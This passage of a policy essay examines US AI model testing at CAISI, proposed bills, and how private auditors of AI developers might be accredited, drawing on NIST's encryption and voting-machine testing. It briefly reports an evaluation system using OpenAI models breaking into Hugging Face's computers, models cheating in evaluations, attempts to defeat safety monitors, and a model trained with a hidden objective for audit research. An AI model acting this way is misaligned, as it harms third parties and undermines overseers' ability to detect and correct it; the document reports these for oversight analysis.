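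Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a company to do anything. UK AISI has more influence inside government because it feeds its work into regulation and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI had only a small part in the Trump administration's biggest decisions about AI models in 2026. That summer the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. According to Transformer, the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among advisers and business leaders who had influence with the president.

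### Secret tests and a public tier

The administration defends secrecy by arguing that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker could use a detailed report to learn which model to choose and which safeguards are weakest.

Jake Taylor, who helped establish NIST's AI safety work in 2023 and now runs Axiomatic AI, wants the centre to publish a second set of evaluations alongside the classified ones. Taylor (2026) calls this a "public tier" in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. It would begin with biodefence, child safety and ways to trace the origin of synthetic material, because a NIST consortium of more than 200 organisations had already built expertise in those fields. Federal agencies could then require sellers of AI systems to supply evidence from the public tests, including what the tester checked, how, and with what uncertainty.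 NIST has used a similar system since 1995 to validate cryptographic products for government buyers.

Some worry that public tests show an adversary what to evade. Taylor argues in response that people trust NIST's encryption standards because NIST developed them in the open. The comparison only partly works, because a benchmark, unlike a good cipher, becomes much less useful once its details are public.

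NIST's face recognition tests are a better precedent, since NIST publishes the method and every product's error rates but withholds the photographs. The centre could do the same for AI without helping attackers much, because companies already advertise their models' hacking scores. Z.ai, for example, published its own ExploitBench result for GLM-5.3. Secrecy is easier to justify for a working jailbreak or an unrepaired flaw, which the centre can report privately to the developer. It is also easier to justify in biodefence, where the test questions could point to dangerous knowledge, so child safety would be a better subject for the first public tests.

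The administration has kept the test results and much of the testing framework secret. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information about the framework. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the agencies set a sensible threshold for a "covered frontier model" or apply it equally to every company. They also have to trust the NSA to decide who sees the assessments, although relying on the NSA led NIST to approve Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with a suspected back door.

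Taylor also thinks the centre tests models too late. He compares it to a chip factory that inspects only finished wafers, instead of measuring them after every step to find out which one went wrong. He writes that his team's main mistake in 2023 was not placing evaluators inside and alongside the AI companies, though it had neither the money nor the access to do so.

An incident in the summer of 2026 supports this argument. During a hacking evaluation, a system using OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in, but OpenAI took another five days to realise that its own test was responsible. Government evaluators working at OpenAI might have realised this sooner.

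But evaluators inside a company would depend on the company for information and might become reluctant to embarrass the people they worked with. Taylor sees this danger in a rival proposal for an industry-funded standards body, which he rejects because it would place "the measurement inside the institutions being measured". He relies on published methods and repeatable results to keep evaluators independent. If the centre sent staff into companies while its reports remained secret, those staff would lack that protection.

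### Closeness to the White House

The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 are the best argument for bringing the centre closer to the president, because officials had expert test results and seem to have made little use of them. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department were the reason for moving the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. ABC News reported that some people also hope the move will bring the centre more money.

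Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so. But Burns's removal showed the staff that the White House could dismiss a director within days for reasons unrelated to the quality of any test. If the centre's reports are secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials describe its findings accurately.

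Leaving the centre under the Commerce Department would not be enough to protect it. The department's main job is to promote business, and in 1953 a commerce secretary forced out the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, over its finding that a battery additive did not work.

British practice suggests that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish its work. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Yet in July 2026 UK AISI published articles about its attempts to defeat the systems that leading AI companies use to monitor their models, and about models cheating in its evaluations. American readers could learn more about some American models from the British government than from their own. The White House could ask CAISSI for advice without controlling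 what it publishes, if a law or a fixed procedure gave the centre the final say over its reports.

### Voluntary access

AI companies voluntarily let the centre test their models. They get free expert testing, and would rather hear about a flaw from a government evaluator than from an attacker. OpenAI publicly called for the centre to be strengthened about a week before the Journal reported the order to stop publishing. If the centre could block a product, companies would have more reason to hide things from it.

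This arrangement is weak because a company can take the free testing and ignore the advice. Transformer points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government has to act on the centre's findings. UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, so the lack of compulsion cannot fully explain why CAISI has had less influence. Companies have credited UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities, which shows that they do act on some findings. They are least likely to cooperate when a finding would delay a profitable release, which is also when the public most needs the testing.

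Government purchasing could give companies a stronger reason to heed the centre's findings without making it a regulator. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys products and services for federal agencies. The tests would be part of procurement for the government's USAi programme. A company that wanted those contracts would have to care about the test results, much as fuel pump makers have to care about NIST's Handbook 44.

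### Testing foreign rivals

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards partly to help American manufacturers compete with British and German ones. The Bureau could still measure foreign products honestly, and an institute abroad could repeat the measurement if anyone doubted it. Institutes abroad can likewise repeat CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models. Japan's AI Safety Institute obtained almost the same ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 as CAISI did.

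But politicians value the centre's reports on Chinese models partly because the reports may help American companies. The US Congress's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre in law "to ensure continued United States leadership" in AI. In his letter, Budd praised the centre for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

The centre's first report on DeepSeek reads as if it had that purpose. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents DeepSeek's models as behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". Adoption measures a model's use in the market, not its quality or safety. The same summary warned that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models.

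The centre's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 was more balanced. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and possibly better at resisting hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. It also reported that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison.

Even if every report is accurate, the centre can give a misleading picture by choosing which models to write about. A hospital deciding between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 can read a full NIST assessment of the Chinese model's weaknesses but not of the American one's. It might conclude that GPT-5.5 has fewer weaknesses, when the centre has just published less about them. The centre could correct this by publishing results from the same tests for every major model already on sale, whatever its country.

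### Bills in Congress

The centre exists at the discretion of the commerce secretary, who could rename it again or close it. On June 18, 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 the following week, sending it to the full House.

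The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in separate appropriations bills. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule limited the amount the committee could authorise to, at the time, $20 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on a higher figure before the bill went further. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee added a duty for the centre to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

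Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop the White House from removing its director or withholding its reports. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency there. Some lawmakers have discussed other departments. Energy has supercomputers and national security experience, while State and War (formerly Defense) know more about diplomacy and military uses. Any of them would free the centre from a department whose mission is economic growth. But the Department of War would be an especially poor place for a neutral tester, because it is a major customer for AI and has fought with Anthropic over how it may use the company's models.

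Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more ambitious plan in their draft Great American AI Act. It would have moved the centre out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing the private organisations that audit AI companies. ArcaMax reports that the draft authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and allowed higher pay for technical experts, but ended the centre's authority after three years. Many Democrats opposed the draft because it would have overridden too many state AI laws, and its sponsors decided to advance parts of it separately.

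One of those parts is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would require large AI developers to publish safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. The commerce secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally. Somebody with legal power would then have a duty to consider evidence about dangerous models, as CAISSI's supporters want.

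But the bill does not mention the centre. It gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the other under secretaries of commerce need Senate confirmation. It also notes that the bill authorises no money or special hiring powers for the new office, yet gives it 180 days to write detailed regulations. The office would have to recruit its own experts or borrow them from the centre, which has already lost several. The post says Christiano is among those who recently left.

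After the break-in at Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing AI models and pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee early that month. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

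## Accrediting private laboratories and auditors

The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent auditors to examine AI developers, and a centre as small as CAISSI could hardly do all the work itself. NIST has dealt with the same shortage of staff in other fields. It could never test every encryption product on the market, so it publishes the requirements, checks that private laboratories are competent to test against them, and reviews the laboratories' reports. A small institute can then vouch for thousands of tests it did not run. But the company that makes the product usually chooses and pays the laboratory.

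### How an encryption product gets its certificate

NIST and its Canadian partner agency have run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program since 1995. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and protects the keys, such as a chip or a software library. The programme checks modules against a standard called FIPS 140, which sets out, for example, which algorithms a module may use, how it must store keys and which tests it must run on itself at startup. The standard has four levels, and at the higher ones the casing must also show signs of tampering or resist it.

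A private laboratory may test cryptographic modules only after NVLAP, NIST's accreditation programme, has approved it. The general rules come from ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard that requires a laboratory to show that it is impartial, that its staff are trained and that its methods work. NIST (2022) adds requirements for cryptographic testing in a separate handbook. Assessors visit the laboratory and question its staff. Accreditation also includes proficiency testing, in which the laboratory usually tests a sample whose correct result the organisers already know. According to NIST, NVLAP itself follows ISO/IEC 17011, a standard for accreditors. Accreditation bodies from other countries review NVLAP's work, much as measurement institutes review each other's calibration claims.

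The maker of a module then hires one of the accredited laboratories. The laboratory studies the design and runs the module. To check the algorithms, it feeds the module inputs from a NIST server, which compares the outputs with the correct ones. The laboratory then sends NIST a report. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the laboratory must pay a fee before the report can go to a reviewer. The reviewer may send questions back to the laboratory or the maker. If the answers are satisfactory, the module goes on a public list of validated products for five years. The reviewers work from the report, so nobody at NIST has to handle the module.

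Makers of cryptographic modules have them validated because federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive data. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* tells agencies that it regards data encrypted with an unvalidated module as "unprotected plaintext".

### What the laboratories catch and miss

The testing improves products. In an early survey of 164 modules, NIST reported that the laboratories had found security flaws in about half of them and documentation errors in nearly all. The makers had to correct both before getting a certificate. The programme has also grown large. NIST had reached certificate number 4391 by December 2022, according to a list in eSecurity Planet's *The U.S. Is Falling Behind on Encryption Standards*.

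Researchers have nevertheless found serious flaws in validated products. In 2010 the German security company SySS examined encrypted USB sticks from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim that had level 2 certificates. The sticks encrypted data correctly, but the program that checked the password on the user's computer always sent the stick the same unlocking signal, so a thief could send that signal without knowing the password. NIST responded that the fault seemed to lie in this program and not in the module it had certified. That was probably accurate, but the data on a lost stick was still at risk. The laboratory tests only what is inside the module's boundary, and the maker decides where that boundary lies.

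In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered that a software library in Infineon's chips had been producing weak RSA keys for at least five years. Infineon had used a shortcut to find prime numbers, which left a pattern in the keys that made some of them practical to break. Some of the affected products had FIPS 140 certificates. The keys encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, and the standard tests did not cover such a pattern. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

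Validation can introduce a flaw. In 2019 Yubico replaced security keys from its FIPS series because the self-tests that the standard requires at start-up left predictable data in a memory buffer. The keys then used that data as if it were random. Yubico's ordinary keys did not have the problem.

A laboratory cannot correct a bad standard. When NIST's standard included the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator, laboratories had to fail any product that replaced the NSA's suspect elliptic curve points with safer ones.

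### Certificates for old versions

A certificate covers one version of a module on named systems. On December 7, 2022, Apple received four certificates for version 11.1 of its encryption library, one for each combination of two processor types and two parts of the operating system. That version was part of the operating systems Apple released in 2020, which it had since replaced twice.

ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that validation can easily cost more than $200,000 and takes 18 to 30 months. It also reports a wait of close to two years before NIST begins its review, so the lower end of that range looks optimistic. If a company releases new software once a year and validation takes two years, the validated version is two releases old when it is certified and seven releases old when the certificate expires. A federal customer may therefore have to choose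 between certified software and software with the latest fixes. NIST has a faster route for fixes to publicly known vulnerabilities, but these must still go through a laboratory and a review.

In June 2024 NIST tried to shorten the queue by offering interim certificates. The testing laboratory atsec explains in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* that these last only two years because the reviewers examine the reports less rigorously. According to the consultancy Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, NIST planned to work down the queue and skip every maker that had not asked for an interim certificate, so companies that wanted the full review had to wait behind others that accepted a lighter one. By late 2024 atsec considered the queue much improved, but ABI Research's estimate suggests that the improvement was limited or did not last.

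Changes in the standard also make certificates obsolete, even when the certified modules are unchanged. NIST set September 21, 2026, as the last day on which agencies could treat modules validated under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, as fully acceptable.

### Voting machines and weak accreditors

Voting machine testing shows how much depends on the accreditor. The Federal Election Commission issued the first national standards for voting equipment in 1990, and an association of state election officials approved a few private laboratories to test equipment against them. The makers paid the laboratories, which kept their findings confidential. In 2004 all three approved laboratories refused to discuss their work with the Associated Press, citing agreements with the makers. The association did not inspect laboratories after approving them because it lacked the resources. Tests took three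 to six months, and a maker could change its software in the meantime, so a state had no guarantee that the machines it bought ran the version that had passed.

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, had University of California researchers examine three voting systems that had passed federal testing. Within about two months, the researchers found serious security weaknesses in all three. Federal testers had put much more effort into checking whether machines survived extreme temperatures and whether programmers had followed style rules than into checking whether an intruder could change the votes.

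By then Congress had given the job to a federal body, the Election Assistance Commission, which uses NVLAP to assess the laboratories. The commission suspended two of them, Ciber and SysTest, in the late 2000s because of poor records and inadequate quality checks. The possibility of suspension means that laboratories have more to worry about than losing customers. But by 2021 only two laboratories remained, and suspending one had become harder because every maker would have had to depend on the other.

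### When the maker picks the tester

A maker that chooses its own tester can look for a lenient one. Suppose a product has a serious flaw that any one laboratory would miss 30% of the time. If the maker can try three laboratories and withhold the unfavourable reports, its chance of getting at least one clean report is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, even if all three laboratories are honest. Laboratories also know that a strict tester may not get the next contract.

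The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a pollution experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Such factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it didn't, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

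The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment achieved by itself. The repeat checks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney, but someone repeating an audit of an AI company would often have to compare judgments instead of readings.

### What AI developers must do and what they have promised

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The annual audits start a year later and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

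According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

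These audits will check less than many people may assume, because the law requires each developer to follow a safety framework that it writes itself, including its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company whose thresholds are too lax. The law bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest, but the developer still hires the auditor. The law also expects auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which exist for accounting but not for AI. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become evidence in lawsuits and "roadmaps for regulators", which gives developers a reason to prefer an auditor who writes bland reports.

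On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI made a looser promise to the White House by signing an accord, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

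The accord contained no dates, so the administration met the companies on December 3 to set some. SpaceX took part in place of xAI. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so the auditors may start work while there is still little to audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House's list of commitments does not include publishing the auditors' findings.

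### Designs for private AI auditing

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most advanced AI models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. AI companies would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, and could coordinate a slowdown in development. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), independent members would make up most of its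 board.

Most of the money would probably come from the companies whose models the body tests, including Hassabis's own. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Tabassi was formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, and Nguyen held a similar post at the NSA. The three would let industry pay for shared testing tools but keep its money away from whoever defines "safe". They also warn that spies would target a body with early access to every leading model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could block a release from the first day.

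Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent AI assessment, wants governments to license private verifiers. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary pilot that Connecticut authorised in May 2026. Under the pilot, Connecticut decides which safety outcomes matter, and outside experts check products against them. A company that takes part can then show its customers a mark. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* argues for a market that rewards verifiers for rigour. Whether it would do so depends on who is buying. A hospital that wants a safe product benefits from a strict verifier, but a developer may want the mark as cheaply as possible, and the hospital may not know which marks are hard to earn. The software vendor Airia found that a draft bill requiring audits by licensed verifiers twice a year leaves most practical details open.

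The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers would not choose their own. This is close to what worked in Gujarat. But a company could presumably opt out again after a harsh report, unless a law or a large customer made it stay.

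A second proposal concerns the classified tests of hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. The director of the NSA both sets the threshold for these tests and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. But several of them depend on the Department of War, which has its own stake as a customer for AI.

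*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has the plan with the widest scope. It calls for auditors to examine whole companies, because a test of one released model does not cover stolen weights, models in internal use or managers who ignore warnings. The plan defines four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

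Brundage and colleagues also want a body that can accredit auditors and revoke their accreditation. Their precedent is the board Congress created in 2002 to oversee accounting firms, after Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts. They would use standard contracts to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and they call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. One possibility is a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, as proposed in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* have an interest in the outcome because they work for organisations that evaluate AI or certify products.

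| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 | NIST | Maker, from an accredited list | Maker | NIST can refuse a certificate, which closes the federal market |
| Illinois law | Legislature, plus the developer's own framework | Developer | Developer | Attorney general |
| White House accord | The companies jointly | Company | Company | Company's board |
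| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body | Mostly industry | The body, once its tests become compulsory |
| Licensed verifiers | State sets outcomes, verifiers choose tests | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Customers, or the state if it makes the scheme compulsory |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse, for auditors | Clearinghouse | Industry, through opt-in fees | Clearinghouse, over auditors |
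| Federal research centres | NSA | Department of War | Government | Federal agencies |
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditing profession, with government approval | Company, within limits | Company, until someone finds a better way | Boards, buyers, insurers and sometimes regulators |

FIPS 140 lets the maker choose and pay the laboratory, as the Illinois law does with auditors. It has lasted three decades partly because NIST reviews every report and can refuse the certificate, in which case the maker would lose its federal customers. Nobody has that role under the White House accord. An AI auditor who reports to the board of the company that hired him and answers to no accreditor would be in a weaker position than the voting machine laboratories were in 2004.

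### Auditing before the tests are ready

Even an independent auditor needs a sound standard to audit against. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of assessing advanced AI, and that a certificate is weak evidence about a model once the model has changed. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks, whereas Illinois will require only annual audits. An accredited auditor who correctly applied a poor test would still produce an official-looking report, and a buyer might trust the product more than if nobody had audited it.

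Supporters of early audits reply that tests improve once people have to use them. Auditors find out which evidence is missing, and their fees pay for better methods and more staff. A shortage of staff is a constraint, and few people will train for the work if nobody is hiring. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, records that respondents to the agency's 2023 consultation said too few people were qualified to evaluate AI.

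The history of product testing supports this reply only when the demand for tests comes from people who suffer when a test is wrong. Underwriters Laboratories began in Chicago in 1894 with money from insurers, who were worried about fires from new electrical equipment. Its first tests were simple, but the insurers had a reason to want better ones because they lost money whenever a dangerous product passed. Voting machine makers, by contrast, lost little when a weak machine passed. Some machines in the 2008 elections were still certified to the 1990 standards, and much of the pressure for stricter testing came from outside researchers who had published the flaws. A developer that needs an auditor by December 31 mainly needs a signed contract, so its demand is less likely to improve the tests.

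Insurers could also be a better source of demand for AI audits, because an insurer that had to pay for damage caused by a model would want to know whether the model's audit was reliable. But many insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to require AI companies that sell to the government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

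In the meantime, Nguyen and colleagues propose that auditors certify a company's processes and monitoring, and label early judgments of models as provisional. This seems the most sensible use of the first audits, because an auditor can already find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept its logs and told its board about failures. Such an audit could establish why OpenAI was so slow to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own test, but it would not show that the company's models were safe.

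Accreditors could also test the auditors. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An accreditor could use a set of models with planted faults as a proficiency test. If auditors had to find eight out of ten faults to pass, an auditor with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass 93% of the time, and one with a 60% chance would pass 17% of the time. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and NIST, in its review of DNA mixtures, criticised most proficiency tests in that field for being too easy. But even an easy test would screen out some incompetent auditors. Illinois asks only for "appropriate expertise", and the White House's December list includes no qualifications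 for auditors.
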